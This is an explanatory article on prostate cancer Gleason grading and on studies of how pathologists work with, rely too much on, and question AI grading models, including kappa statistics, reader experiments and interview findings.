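# Pathologists and AI cancer grading: learning to work with a model and to question its output

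## How is prostate cancer graded, and what does a grading model add?

Prostate cancer is the second most common cancer in men, but many of the tumours doctors find would never harm the patient. Urologists rely heavily on a grade to tell which tumours are dangerous. To assign it, a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, looks at a sample of the tumour under a microscope and judges how far its glands have lost their normal shape. The grading system is named after Donald Gleason, the American pathologist who devised it in the 1960s.

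Grading models are recent machine-learning systems that analyse a high-resolution scan of the glass slide (a whole-slide image), mark the areas that look like cancer and propose a grade. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Evaluation of Prostate Pathology* (Egevad, Camilloni and colleagues, 2025) lists seven commercial products for prostate biopsies, including Paige Prostate, though some only detect cancer and leave the grading to the pathologist. A pathologist who uses a grading model has two grades for the same tumour, her own and the model's, and when they differ, usually only further opinions can settle the matter.

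### From needle to report

A hollow needle removes the tissue in thin cylinders called cores. A typical case has 12 to 18 cores and takes between 20 minutes and more than an hour to report, according to *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (Saraf, Teng and colleagues, 2026). Under the European Association of Urology (EAU) guideline (2026), technicians should keep cores from different parts of the prostate apart, record their number and length, embed them in paraffin wax and slice each block at three depths, which makes a small tumour harder to miss. They should stain the slices with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard purple and pink dyes, and may keep some slices unstained for immunohistochemistry, extra staining that shows particular proteins.

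The pathologist first decides whether the biopsy contains cancer and, if it does, grades it. According to EAU figures, in fewer than 5% of biopsies she finds a small focus that is suspicious but not enough for a diagnosis (atypical small acinar proliferation, or ASAP). She can then order extra stains, ask for deeper cuts or consult a colleague.

*Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* (Gordetsky and Epstein, 2016) describes the three Gleason patterns that pathologists still assign on needle biopsies, numbered 3 to 5. They no longer assign patterns 1 and 2 from Gleason's original scale on these biopsies. In pattern 3, the glands are well formed and separate enough to draw a circle around each one. In pattern 4, they are poorly formed, fused or cribriform (full of holes like a sieve). Pattern 5 has hardly any glands, and the cells appear in solid sheets, in cords or singly.

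Many tumours mix patterns, so the Gleason score adds the number of the most common pattern to that of the next most common. If a biopsy contains three patterns, the highest is used as the second number, however little of it there is. A tumour with only pattern 3 scores 3+3=6, which is the lowest score in practice, though a patient could easily mistake it for a middling result on a scale that ends at ten. Pathologists also report one of five Grade Groups, which start at 1 and separate 3+4=7 from 4+3=7.

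| Grade Group | Gleason score | Free of recurrence five years after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3+3=6 | 96% |
| 2 | 3+4=7 | 88% |
| 3 | 4+3=7 | 63% |
| 4 | 4+4, 3+5 or 5+3=8 | 48% |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | 26% |

Gordetsky and Epstein report these percentages from 20,845 surgically removed prostates. Recurrence here means that prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, rose again after the operation. The steepest drop is between Grade Groups 2 and 3, both of which are Gleason 7.

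Suppose a core contains 10 mm of cancer. One pathologist judges that 5.5 mm is pattern 3 and 4.5 mm is pattern 4, and reports 3+4=7, Grade Group 2. A colleague assigns one more millimetre to pattern 4 and reports 4+3=7, Grade Group 3. If the man's PSA is below 10 ng/mL and a finger examination finds no growth beyond the prostate, the pocket edition of the European guideline, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026), would class his disease as favourable intermediate-risk on the first report and unfavourable intermediate-risk on the second. He needs no further imaging after the first report, but after the second he should have a scan to look for spread, and the guideline rules out active surveillance.

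Active surveillance means regular PSA tests, examinations and repeat biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer shows signs of progressing. It can spare men the side effects of treatment, which the review *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Prostate Cancer* says can include incontinence and impotence after surgery, and bladder and bowel damage after radiotherapy. The risk of waiting is small for well-chosen patients. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* cites a cohort of 2,155 men on surveillance in which 1.4% had metastases within ten years and 0.1% died of the disease. About half were eventually treated.

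In practice, the man with 45% pattern 4 might not get surveillance even if his cancer is graded as Grade Group 2. Cornford and colleagues recommend surveillance for all suitable low-risk patients but only for selected men in Grade Group 2, such as those with less than 10% pattern 4. The decision therefore often depends on very small areas. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders (2025), in *Current grading of prostate cancer*, describe a tumour that is 96% pattern 3 and 4% cords that could be pattern 4 or pattern 5. If the pathologist reads the cords as pattern 4, the tumour is 3+4=7 and the man may be eligible for surveillance, but if they are read as pattern 5, it is 3+5=8, Grade Group 4, a high-risk cancer that calls for treatment. They describe such dilemmas as part of daily practice.

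### Why competent pathologists disagree

Pathologists agree well on whether prostate cancer is present, but less well on its grade. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six specialists' agreement on whether tissue was cancerous or benign had a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa fell to 0.67 when they also had to separate Grade Group 1 from higher grades.

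*Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer* (Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues, 2020) looks most closely at why pathologists disagree. Twenty-three leading specialists from around the world graded images of 87 biopsies, and in 36 of them no grade received two-thirds of the votes. The collection deliberately included hard cases, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. In 13 of the 36, the specialists could not agree whether they were seeing pattern 4 or pattern 3 cut at an awkward angle, because a slice that only grazes the edge of a well-formed gland makes it look poorly formed. In seven, they disagreed about the proportions of patterns 3 and 4, as in the 10 mm core above. In eight, they disagreed about whether to count a little pattern 3 in a tumour that was mostly pattern 4, and in six about whether there was a small area of pattern 5. The last two cases involved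 unusual structures.

Even careful pathologists disagree, because the patterns shade into one another and pathologists estimate the proportions by eye, then have to assign one of five grades. The rules have also changed. According to the EAU guideline, a 2005 revision moved 20% of tumours that had scored 6 up to a score of 7 or higher. Pathologists outside the specialist centres tend to grade lower than the experts. The evidence review *Low-risk prostate lesions* describes a comparison of 73 pathologists and 12 residents with an expert consensus, in which 22.5% of the grades were too low and 7.0% too high.

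### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement flatters graders, because two people who guessed would sometimes match. Kappa takes out the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As an example, two pathologists each sort the same 100 biopsies into Grade Group 1 or higher. The first puts 60 in Grade Group 1, the second puts 50 there, and they agree on 80 biopsies. If they had sorted at random with the same totals, they would both have chosen Grade Group 1 in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases and a higher group in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. On the verbal scale of Landis and Koch, which *Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling* uses, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and anything higher is near-perfect.

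Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the skill of the graders. If each pathologist had put 90 biopsies in Grade Group 1 and they had still agreed on 80, the agreement expected by chance would have been 82%, and kappa would have been just below zero.

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between Grade Groups 2 and 3 the same as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. On a five-group scale, a one-step difference receives a quarter of the full penalty with linear weights and a sixteenth with quadratic weights, which square the distance. The choice of weights changes the result a great deal. If two pathologists each spread their cases evenly over the five groups, match exactly in 60% of them and differ by one step in the rest, the same grades give a plain kappa of 0.50, a linear kappa of 0.75 and a quadratic kappa of 0.90.

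Quadratic kappa can be high even when graders often disagree. In *Multinational, Multicenter Evaluation of Prostate Cancer Tissue in Sub-Saharan Africa*, general pathologists from African countries at first agreed with an American specialist in only about 46% of cases, yet the quadratic kappa was 0.77. Egevad and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that most older studies of pathologists used linear weights while studies of AI commonly use quadratic ones, so a model's higher kappa may not mean that it grades better. Quadratic weighting also gives only a small penalty to the one-step error between 3+4 and 4+3, even though that can be the error that matters most for a patient.

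### How developers build a grading model

One method trains a model on regions that experts have labelled. For the model that Saraf and colleagues describe, 27 pathologists made 469,577 annotations on 2,115 slides, and more senior colleagues checked the work twice. The pathologists labelled benign glands and patterns 3, 4 and 5. They also labelled nerves, blood vessels, inflammation and damaged tissue so that the model would not mistake these for tumour. Training adjusts a neural network until its outlines and labels are close to the pathologists'. Because the output consists of regions, a pathologist can see which glands led to the grade.

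The model's output reflects the conventions used to label its training data. Saraf and colleagues had ASAP labelled as pattern 3 because they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. A pathologist who does not know this may take a patch marked "pattern 3" to be definite cancer. They also had intraductal carcinoma, cancer that grows inside existing ducts, labelled as pattern 4, so the model cannot report it separately. The pathologist has to look for it herself, because the European guideline excludes men with intraductal carcinoma from surveillance.

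The other method needs only the final report. Developers cut each slide image into small tiles and give the network a single label for the whole slide or case, such as "Grade Group 2". The network then learns which features in the tiles best predict that label. This approach, called weak supervision, makes very large collections usable because nobody has to draw anything, and it may pick up useful features that no textbook lists. However, it is hard to tell which features determine the grade. Egevad and colleagues give the example of two laboratories, one of which contributes more high-grade cases. The network can learn to associate the look of that laboratory's slides with a high grade, and will then grade its patients' cancers too high.

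Human disagreement enters a model by either route. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, the annotators' labels differed from the grades supplied with the images mostly at the borders between patterns 3 and 4 and between patterns 4 and 5. A model trained on such labels will grade borderline glands consistently, but it may consistently favour the higher or the lower pattern. In 2020, Egevad and colleagues ran a model on their 87 biopsies, and it chose 4+3 in six of the seven disputes between 3+4 and 4+3. The model of Saraf and colleagues matched the specialists' Grade Group exactly in 57 of 109 cancers, and when it differed, its grade was more often higher than lower. These are two models and few cases, but a model that favoured the higher grade would put the man with the 10 mm core in Grade Group 3.

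Models do well on average when compared with groups of pathologists. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2023) compared one model with ten pathologists on 227 slides. The pathologists' quadratic kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, and the model's was 0.77. Where at least six pathologists had chosen the same grade, the model's agreement with them rose to 0.90, so it had most trouble on the slides where the pathologists also disagreed. However, the model tested on the 87 biopsies from 2020 gave 6 of them a grade that none of the 23 specialists had chosen. According to the EAU guideline, such algorithms can grade at the level of experienced specialists but need more extensive and prospective validation before they enter daily practice.

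Products differ in what they show the pathologist. In the experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), pathologists saw two copies of the biopsy side by side, one plain and one with coloured outlines around each gland that the model classified as cancer. The outlines were yellow for pattern 3, orange for pattern 4 and red for pattern 5. Pathologists also received the estimated percentage of each pattern, the Gleason score and the Grade Group. They could use the outlines to check the grade gland by gland, but each outlined gland had only one colour, so a borderline gland looked as certain as a clear example of its pattern.

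### Four combinations of right and wrong

For any biopsy, the pathologist's first grade may be right or wrong, and so may the model's.

| Pathologist's first grade | Model's grade | Good response | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the grade | Hardly any, since the two agree |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the grade | Switching to the model's grade: over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switch to the model's grade | Keeping the first grade: under-reliance |
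| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both and look again | Accepting the model's grade: over-reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. When the pathologist and the model reach the same wrong grade, their agreement is a hazard because nothing on the screen prompts the pathologist to look again.

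Average accuracy cannot show which of these is happening. Suppose that on 100 biopsies the pathologist and the model are both right in 60, only the pathologist is right in 10, only the model is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. The pathologist alone grades 70 correctly, and the model grades 80 correctly. Give the model to three pathologists with this same record, and assume that the 10 biopsies both got wrong stay wrong. Anna adopts the model's grade every time they differ, so she gains 20 and loses 10. Ben keeps all his correct grades but accepts only half of the model's useful corrections, so he gains 10 and loses none. Clara gains 15 and loses 5. All three now grade 80 correctly. They would look the same in a study that reported only the rise from 70 to 80, although Anna needs to learn when to doubt the model and Ben needs to learn when to believe it. Anna's result also shows that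 a pathologist's accuracy can improve without any judgement, as long as the model is more accurate than the pathologist.

A grade counts as "right" in a study if it matches the reference standard, which is usually the opinion of specialists. For a tumour on the border between 3+4 and 4+3, a different panel might choose the other grade, and a pathologist's change of mind that was scored as over-reliance on the model would then count as a sensible correction.

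### Second read and concurrent read

Sorting cases into those four rows requires a record of what the pathologist thought before she saw the model's grade. A second read provides this record because she enters her diagnosis before the output appears. In a concurrent read, the output is available from the start of the case. It can help her notice a small focus of cancer straight away, but it can also bias her grade towards the model's (anchoring), and there is no independent first grade to show whether it did.

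Egevad and colleagues argue in the 2025 review that the second read should be compulsory. Pathologists would have to record a diagnosis and grade before seeing the software's, which would keep them attentive and their skills in use. They could amend the report afterwards, since it would be absurd to forbid a correction when the model had found a tumour they had missed. The system would log each change.

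Bulten and colleagues use "second-read" for their assisted session, held at least three months after the first, but it was a concurrent read because the model's output was on the screen from the beginning. After each case, they asked the pathologists whether the model had influenced them. The assisted grades can also be compared with the earlier, unassisted ones, but pathologists do not always repeat their own grades, so a change between the two sessions may have had nothing to do with the model.

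## Do pathologists grade better with a model than without one?

On average, pathologists grade better with a model. In controlled studies, their grades were closer to those of specialists when they could see a model's output. The gains were modest and mostly among pathologists who had been less accurate than the model. The average can also improve even when the model's mistakes cause some pathologists to assign wrong grades.

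### The two experiments of 2020

The main early evidence comes from two experiments with models that are now at least six years old. In *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2020) gave 20 general pathologists the same 240 biopsies from two American laboratories. Each pathologist graded every biopsy once with the model and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The researchers randomly divided the pathologists into two groups. In the first round, one group graded a batch of ten biopsies with the model while the other graded the same ten without it, and the groups switched for the next ten.

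This crossover design compares each pathologist with herself, so differences in skill between pathologists do not affect the comparison. Because the groups worked under the two conditions in opposite orders, practice and memory should not favour either one.

The pathologists chose the same grade as the majority of a specialist panel in 75.3% of readings with the model's help, compared with 69.7% without it, a gain of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 7.9). On Grade Group 1 biopsies, where overgrading can lead to unnecessary treatment, agreement rose from 72.3% to 78.5%. The pathologists also detected tumours better and felt more confident when they used the model. Dave Steiner of Google Health, one of the researchers, says in the interview *AI Improves Accuracy of Prostate Cancer Grading* that they spent about 13% less time on each biopsy.

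Bulten and colleagues recruited 11 pathologists and three trainees from eight countries. The panel graded 100 biopsies unaided and, at least three months later, graded them again with the model's help. Their median quadratic kappa against the consensus of three specialists rose from 0.799 to 0.872. Twelve of the 14 then repeated the exercise on the 87 biopsies that had divided Egevad's international specialists, with two weeks between readings. Their median kappa rose from 0.733 to 0.786.

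Everyone worked unaided first, so this was not a true crossover, and some of the gain may have come from practice with the viewer or from seeing the same biopsies again. Bulten and colleagues mixed 60 new biopsies into the first assisted session, and the panel's kappa on these was 0.910, so the pathologists did not need to have seen a biopsy before to grade it well. However, the new biopsies were easier for the model, which scored 0.905 on them, and nobody graded them unaided, so they cannot show how much the model helped.

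### Did the pathologists and the model together beat the model alone?

In both of Bulten's tests, the median pathologist with the model scored higher than either the median pathologist or the model alone.

| Quadratic kappa | 100 biopsies from the hospital that supplied the training data | 87 difficult biopsies from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists alone (median) | 0.799 | 0.733 |
| Model alone | 0.854 | 0.748 |
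| Pathologists with the model (median) | 0.872 | 0.786 |

A pathologist who copied the model every time would have matched its score. On the 100 biopsies, copying would have raised the median pathologist's score by 0.055. The actual rise was 0.073, so most of the benefit could have come without any judgement about when to trust the model. On the 87 difficult biopsies, copying would have raised the score by only 0.015, but the actual rise was 0.053. The pathologists probably accepted some of the model's grades and rejected others, although seeing the same biopsies again after only two weeks may also have helped.

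*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports a similar result for another tissue task, in which pathologists looked for invasive cancer and high-grade dysplasia, a severe precancerous change. The pathologists alone and the model alone each had a linear kappa of about 0.675. With the model's help, the pathologists reached 0.73, although simply copying the model's answers would not have improved their score on average.

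The benefit was uneven. Ten of Bulten's 14 readers scored below the model when grading the 100 biopsies unaided, and nine of those ten improved with its help. None of the four who had outscored the model improved, but no reader's kappa fell by more than 0.013. Readers with less than 15 years' experience gained most. Some of this pattern would appear even with a useless model, because people who score unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next. On the 87 difficult biopsies, 11 of the 12 readers improved, and experience made no clear difference.

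A kappa of 0.87 does not mean "87% correct". The model of Saraf and colleagues also had a quadratic kappa of 0.87, but it matched the specialists exactly in only about half of the cancers. Its linear kappa was 0.76 and its plain kappa 0.53. It put 16 of the 24 Grade Group 2 cancers in Grade Group 3, which could rule out surveillance for those men.

### What an average gain can hide

The gain of 5.6 points in the experiment by Nagpal and colleagues could have come from many different mixes of corrections and new errors, as could the equal scores of Anna, Ben and Clara. To find the harm, researchers have to separate the biopsies the model graded correctly from those it got wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 biopsies out of 100. Without it, a pathologist correctly grades 62 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 70. With it, she correctly grades 72 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20.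 Her total rises to 76, even though she gets half as many right where the model is wrong. A crossover study provides the data for this comparison because every biopsy is graded both with and without the model, but an overall average doesn't show the two groups separately.

Some harm of this kind occurred in the study by Nagpal and colleagues. Steiner said in the interview that pathologists could often ignore the model's errors, but "this was not always the case". He wanted more research on how a model's errors interact with a pathologist's own uncertainty, and on ways to reduce over-reliance.

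*Artificial Intelligence as a Second Reader in Prostate Core Needle Biopsies*, an unpublished draft from a hospital group in Istanbul, counts the grades that changed for the worse when pathologists used a model. The draft is still under revision, so the figures may change. Four pathologists without specialist training in urological pathology graded biopsies unaided and then, after a two-week break, with Paige Prostate. The results below are for 138 cores with a usable grade from every reader.

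| Pathologist | Grades changed | Closer to the reference | Further from it | Exact match, unaided | Exact match, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 36 | 7 | 47.8% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 51 | 26 | 25 | 50.7% | 48.6% |
| 3 | 69 | 37 | 21 | 46.4% | 52.2% |
| 4 | 81 | 35 | 39 | 52.9% | 52.2% |

Altogether, the pathologists moved 134 grades closer to the reference and 92 further from it. Exact agreement rose only from 49.5% to 52.7%. As in Bulten's panel, the pathologists who improved were those who had started with the lowest agreement. Pathologist 4 changed the most grades but was no more accurate afterwards.

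Wrong advice may not explain all 92. Only a comparison group that read the biopsies twice without a model could show how many grades would have changed anyway. On the other hand, the reference grades favoured the model. When the model agreed with the hospital's original report, their shared grade became the reference. A senior expert regraded only the cores on which they differed. A pathologist who followed the model would therefore tend to look more accurate than if she were compared with an independent panel.

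Three benign cores from the same draft show the influence of wrong advice more clearly. All four pathologists had agreed on the diagnosis when working unaided. The model marked tumour in each core, and some of the pathologists then changed their diagnosis to suspicious or malignant.

### Agreement, confidence and speed

With the model, the pathologists in Istanbul became much more consistent with one another. The average quadratic kappa between pairs rose from 0.681 to 0.875, while their kappa against the reference rose only from 0.763 to 0.805. Unaided, they had agreed more with the reference than with each other, but the model reversed this. Most likely, seeing the same output drew them towards the same grades, including some wrong ones. Bulten's readers also became more consistent, with the median kappa between pairs rising from 0.737 to 0.859, but they still agreed slightly more with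 the reference than with each other.

Consistency matters in itself, because a man's treatment should not depend on which pathologist reads his biopsy. But if two pathologists use the same model, the second opinion is less independent than it appears, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the grade is right.

In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection* (2026), three specialists at two Dutch hospitals graded biopsies alone, then graded them again after seeing the output of Paige Prostate. They changed the Grade Group in 30 of 182 samples with cancer, including 11 changes between Grade Groups 1 and 2, and became more confident in their grading. But greater confidence is not evidence of better grading, and the reference standard was the specialists' own unaided diagnosis. The results therefore show how often they changed a grade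 after seeing the model's output, but not whether the new grades were better.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Most of Bulten's readers thought the model made them faster, but nobody timed them. In Istanbul, two pathologists took a few seconds less per core with the model and two took a few seconds more. *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* cites a test on 593 slides in which a general pathologist worked faster with a model and agreed more with the experts' grades, but one person's results are weak evidence about pathologists in general.

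Some studies that seem to be about grading mainly test whether pathologists can find cancer. The FDA, the US regulator, evaluated a study of Paige Prostate in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slide images, with and without the software, to tell cancerous slides from benign ones. Pathologists have less room to improve at detection than at grading. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Cancer Diagnosis Improves the Efficiency of Pathologists in Prostatic Biopsies* (Eloy, Marques and colleagues, 2023), four pathologists were 95% accurate at diagnosing cancer without the model and stayed at that level with it.

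Reader studies also simplify the work. Bulten's panel graded one biopsy at a time, whereas a hospital pathologist combines many cores into one patient's diagnosis. The panel had no training with the model, and Bulten and colleagues think training might have increased the benefit. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) point out in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* that hospitals cannot easily copy the design to find out what happens in practice, because reading every case twice could delay the report.

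### The reference standard is also an opinion

Three specialists set the reference standard for Bulten's 100 biopsies, first grading them independently. When they could not agree on a grade, the specialist furthest from the other two saw their grades, without names, and could reconsider. If they still disagreed, all three discussed the biopsy. This procedure gives every case a single grade, but the other specialists' grades can influence the one who reconsiders, much as a model's grade can influence a pathologist who sees it.

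Disagreement among the specialists limits how well anyone can score. On the 87 difficult biopsies, the average quadratic kappa between pairs of specialists was 0.819. The assisted pathologists' 0.786 was close to this, and a higher score would not necessarily have meant better grading. On a second set of 159 cores, the model of Tolkach and colleagues again scored higher where the pathologists had reached a consensus (0.855) than overall (0.72).

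Researchers could instead compare the biopsy with the whole prostate after surgery. *Clinical advantages in providing AI assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025) describes a test of how well biopsy diagnoses made with and without Paige Prostate predicted the Grade Group, tumour size and percentage of pattern 4 in the removed organ. One of its two groups had only 25 patients. The whole organ shows more of the cancer than a biopsy does, but a pathologist still has to grade it, and the comparison leaves out men who choose surveillance over surgery. A needle can also miss the most aggressive part of a tumour, and then even a perfect reading of the biopsy will not match the organ's grade.

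Steiner suggested testing whether grades assigned with a model's help predict patients' outcomes more accurately than grades assigned without one. That would avoid treating the specialists' opinion as the truth, but it would take years, because prostate cancer usually progresses slowly. The grade also influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. A man whose cancer receives a higher grade is more likely to have treatment, and if he then does well, the treatment may have worked or the grade may have been too high.

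## What do pathologists want to know about a model before they use it?

Before using a grading model, pathologists want to know where it does well and badly, what information it receives, whose grading standards it follows and which errors its developers tried hardest to avoid. Most do not ask how it works internally. In several interview studies, they also asked for time to test a model on their own slides, because they expect to remain responsible for the diagnosis.

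### The *Hello AI* interviews

Winter and Wilcox (2019) describe in *Hello AI* how they and their colleagues at Google, including Carrie Cai, asked 21 pathologists what they wanted to know about a model before using it. They interviewed the pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. People who have never seen such a model may not know what to ask, so the later interviews could bring out questions that a survey beforehand would have missed.

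The pathologists asked for general facts about the model at the start, as well as the reasons for particular predictions. An explanation of a single grade, such as a highlighted gland, would not have shown them whether the model usually graded such glands too high.

The study recorded what pathologists wanted to know, which may differ from what would help them grade better. The same team later built training materials from the answers and tried them out on another group.

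### Four kinds of information

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, sort the requests into four kinds: capabilities and limitations, functionality, medical point of view and design objective.

Pathologists' questions about capabilities and limitations covered the model's overall accuracy and its performance on tissue that people find difficult, such as crushed cores or cribriform glands. High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on difficult tissue. For example, a model that correctly graded 86 of 90 straightforward biopsies but only 4 of 10 with crushed tissue would be 90% accurate, yet it would give little help where it was needed to a pathologist who also struggles with crushed tissue. The Google team could not at first say how its model performed on difficult tissue, because its labels included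 only the Gleason grade.

Separate figures for each grade did not satisfy the pathologists either, because they did not know how their own error rates compared with the model's. They found it more useful to start from their own first impression. For example, a pathologist who thinks a case is Grade Group 2 would want to know how likely she is to be grading too high, and how likely the model is to do the same.

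Functionality covers what information the model uses. A pathologist may know the patient's history and current treatment, while the model may have only the image. King, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, heard similar concerns from pathologists in the north of England. One wondered whether a model would classify a lymph node as negative when the slide did not contain a full section of it. The same could happen with a prostate core that had mostly come off the slide. An unmarked image might mean that there was no cancer, or hardly any tissue to analyse.

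Cai and colleagues use the term "medical point of view" for the source of a model's labels and the model's tendency to grade high or low. The source matters because a model learns the habits of whoever labelled its training data. The Google team found that general pathologists sometimes put Grade Group 1 cancers in Grade Group 2, and a model trained on their labels would probably do the same. In the later study, one participant wrote that they might have been "more apt to ignore the model" if they hadn't known how well it agreed with specialists.

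Whether a model tends to grade too high or too low affects how much weight its disagreement with a pathologist deserves. The model that Saraf and colleagues tested, for example, tended to put Grade Group 2 cancers in Grade Group 3. A pathologist who leans towards Grade Group 2 has little reason to change her mind when that model proposes 3. If she leans towards 3 and the model proposes 2, she has more reason to look again, because that goes against the model's tendency.

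The design objective is what the developers optimised the model to do. They may have built it to work alone or alongside a pathologist, and they have to decide which errors matter most. Paige explains in *AI is Not Here to Replace You* that its prostate software favours sensitivity (the share of cancers it marks), which slightly lowers specificity (the share of benign samples it leaves unmarked).

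The choice changes what a mark on the screen means. Suppose a laboratory runs a model on 1,000 cores, 300 of which contain cancer, and can choose between two settings:

| | 97% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 98% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 9 | 30 |
| False alarms | 70 | 14 |
| Share of marked cores that are benign | 19% | 5% |
| Share of unmarked cores with cancer | 1.4% | 4.2% |

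A pathologist using the more sensitive setting can expect almost one in five marked cores to be benign. She can trust the marks more at the more specific setting, but has to search the unmarked cores more carefully.

The pathologists who advised Google objected far more to missed tumours than to false alarms. They reasoned that they would notice and reject a false alarm, but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the model had missed. The developers then adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours. However, pathologists do not always reject false alarms, as the three benign cores in the Istanbul study showed.

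Much of this list also appears in advice for other kinds of tissue. *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, a 2026 review, recommends that hospitals give users a fact sheet on each model's intended use, training data, known limitations and performance in different subgroups. The fact sheet should also warn against unsuitable uses and explain when to stop using the model, which matters if its performance gets worse after a laboratory adopts it.

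### How far is a model like a colleague?

The pathologists in *Hello AI* compared these questions with what they know about a colleague when they ask for a second opinion. They know her standards and how well her judgement fits their own way of diagnosing. If she readily calls borderline glands pattern 4, her 4+3 is weaker evidence than the same grade from someone who usually grades low. The comparison helps explain why pathologists want general facts about a model, since a grade is hard to interpret without knowing the grader's habits.

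Pathologists learn each other's habits by working together. For *Making AI's Impact on Pathology Visible*, Milota, Drogt and Jongsma (2023) observed and filmed the staff of a Dutch pathology department. Trainees there learn to read slides as apprentices to experienced pathologists, and several pointed out that each expert has their own "modus operandi". But nobody has had time to learn how a new model behaves, so pathologists depend on what the developer tells them.

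A developer can run a model on thousands of slides and measure its tendencies more precisely than anyone could measure a colleague's. But the results may not hold in another laboratory. Milota and colleagues found that each laboratory has its own "recipe book" for staining. One technician said that even another laboratory on the same hospital campus used different liquids and methods. Unlike a pathologist's colleagues, who are used to the local stain, a model may never have processed slides that look like the laboratory's own.

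A colleague can also give reasons. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, studied a British breast screening programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The first leaves a short comment for the second, who knows from shared training what it means. The researchers also watched radiologists try a prototype computer system that was meant to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had the extra work of figuring out why it had marked a spot and whether they could ignore it.

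Hospitals never adopted that system, which had a high rate of false marks. Procter and colleagues argue that a more accurate one would still need to explain its output, because accuracy can vary with the type of lesion and change over time, and because doctors have to justify their own decisions. A modern grading model provides more detail than those marks. It can outline a gland in orange to label it pattern 4, for instance, but the colour alone does not show why the gland is not pattern 3.

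Colleagues do not always explain themselves well either. In interviews by King et al., several pathologists said that they do not necessarily know which features a colleague has relied on, and that experienced pathologists may struggle to put their reasoning into words. Even so, a pathologist can ask a colleague to look again at a particular gland, or ask how sure she is.

The comparison is least reliable for mistakes. Cai and colleagues describe how a model may split a single gland, labeling one half cancerous and the other benign. No pathologist would do this, because she knows that a gland is one biological structure. The model has only learned to associate visual patterns with labels. An error this strange can make a pathologist distrust a model that is usually right.

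Strange errors also make it harder to predict where a model will fail. A colleague who grades difficult biopsies well can probably grade easy ones too, but pathologists cannot assume the same of a model. They therefore need examples of a model's typical mistakes as well as its error rate.

### Learning a model's habits through use

The radiologists in the breast-screening study gradually learned some of the ways the system tended to behave. One dismissed a mark because the system often picked out artefacts along the edge of the film. Procter and colleagues call this knowledge a "biography" of the system. They warn that it was probably partial and inaccurate, because the radiologists had watched the system's behaviour without knowing in detail how the system worked.

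They suggest that hospitals keep a shared, searchable record of a model's past outputs, the diagnoses that later proved correct and how colleagues responded. A pathologist with a puzzling biopsy could look up similar ones and see how well the model had graded them. If she found none, the biopsy might be unusual and the model's grade less reliable. For a borderline prostate tumour, though, the "correct" grade in the record would usually be another pathologist's opinion.

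King and colleagues also found that pathologists wanted to get to know a model by using it. They interviewed 20 pathologists and 5 trainees from five British hospital organisations. Most did not mind if a model was a "black box" that didn't explain its conclusions, provided that proper testing had shown it to be accurate and useful. Some even worried that insisting on explanations would limit what a model could do. After the interviews, the team largely abandoned its initial theory, based on earlier publications, that pathologists would need explanations before they trusted a model.

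These interviewees wanted developers to test models on ordinary slides, including poor-quality ones. They also wanted each department to try a model for itself and write local guidance on its use. Like the pathologists in *Hello AI*, they asked about strengths, weaknesses and training data, but they put more emphasis on finding out for themselves. But they had not yet worked with AI and might have answered differently if they had.

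### Who answers for the grade?

Drogt, Milota and colleagues interviewed 24 people at two Dutch hospitals, including 15 pathologists, for *Integrating artificial intelligence in pathology* (2022). Half of the 24 had helped to develop or validate AI tools. Some imagined AI as an extra expert or a teacher, others as a tool for counting cells or sorting cases. Most assumed that the pathologist would remain responsible for the diagnosis, and many saw no need to know every step of a model's calculation.

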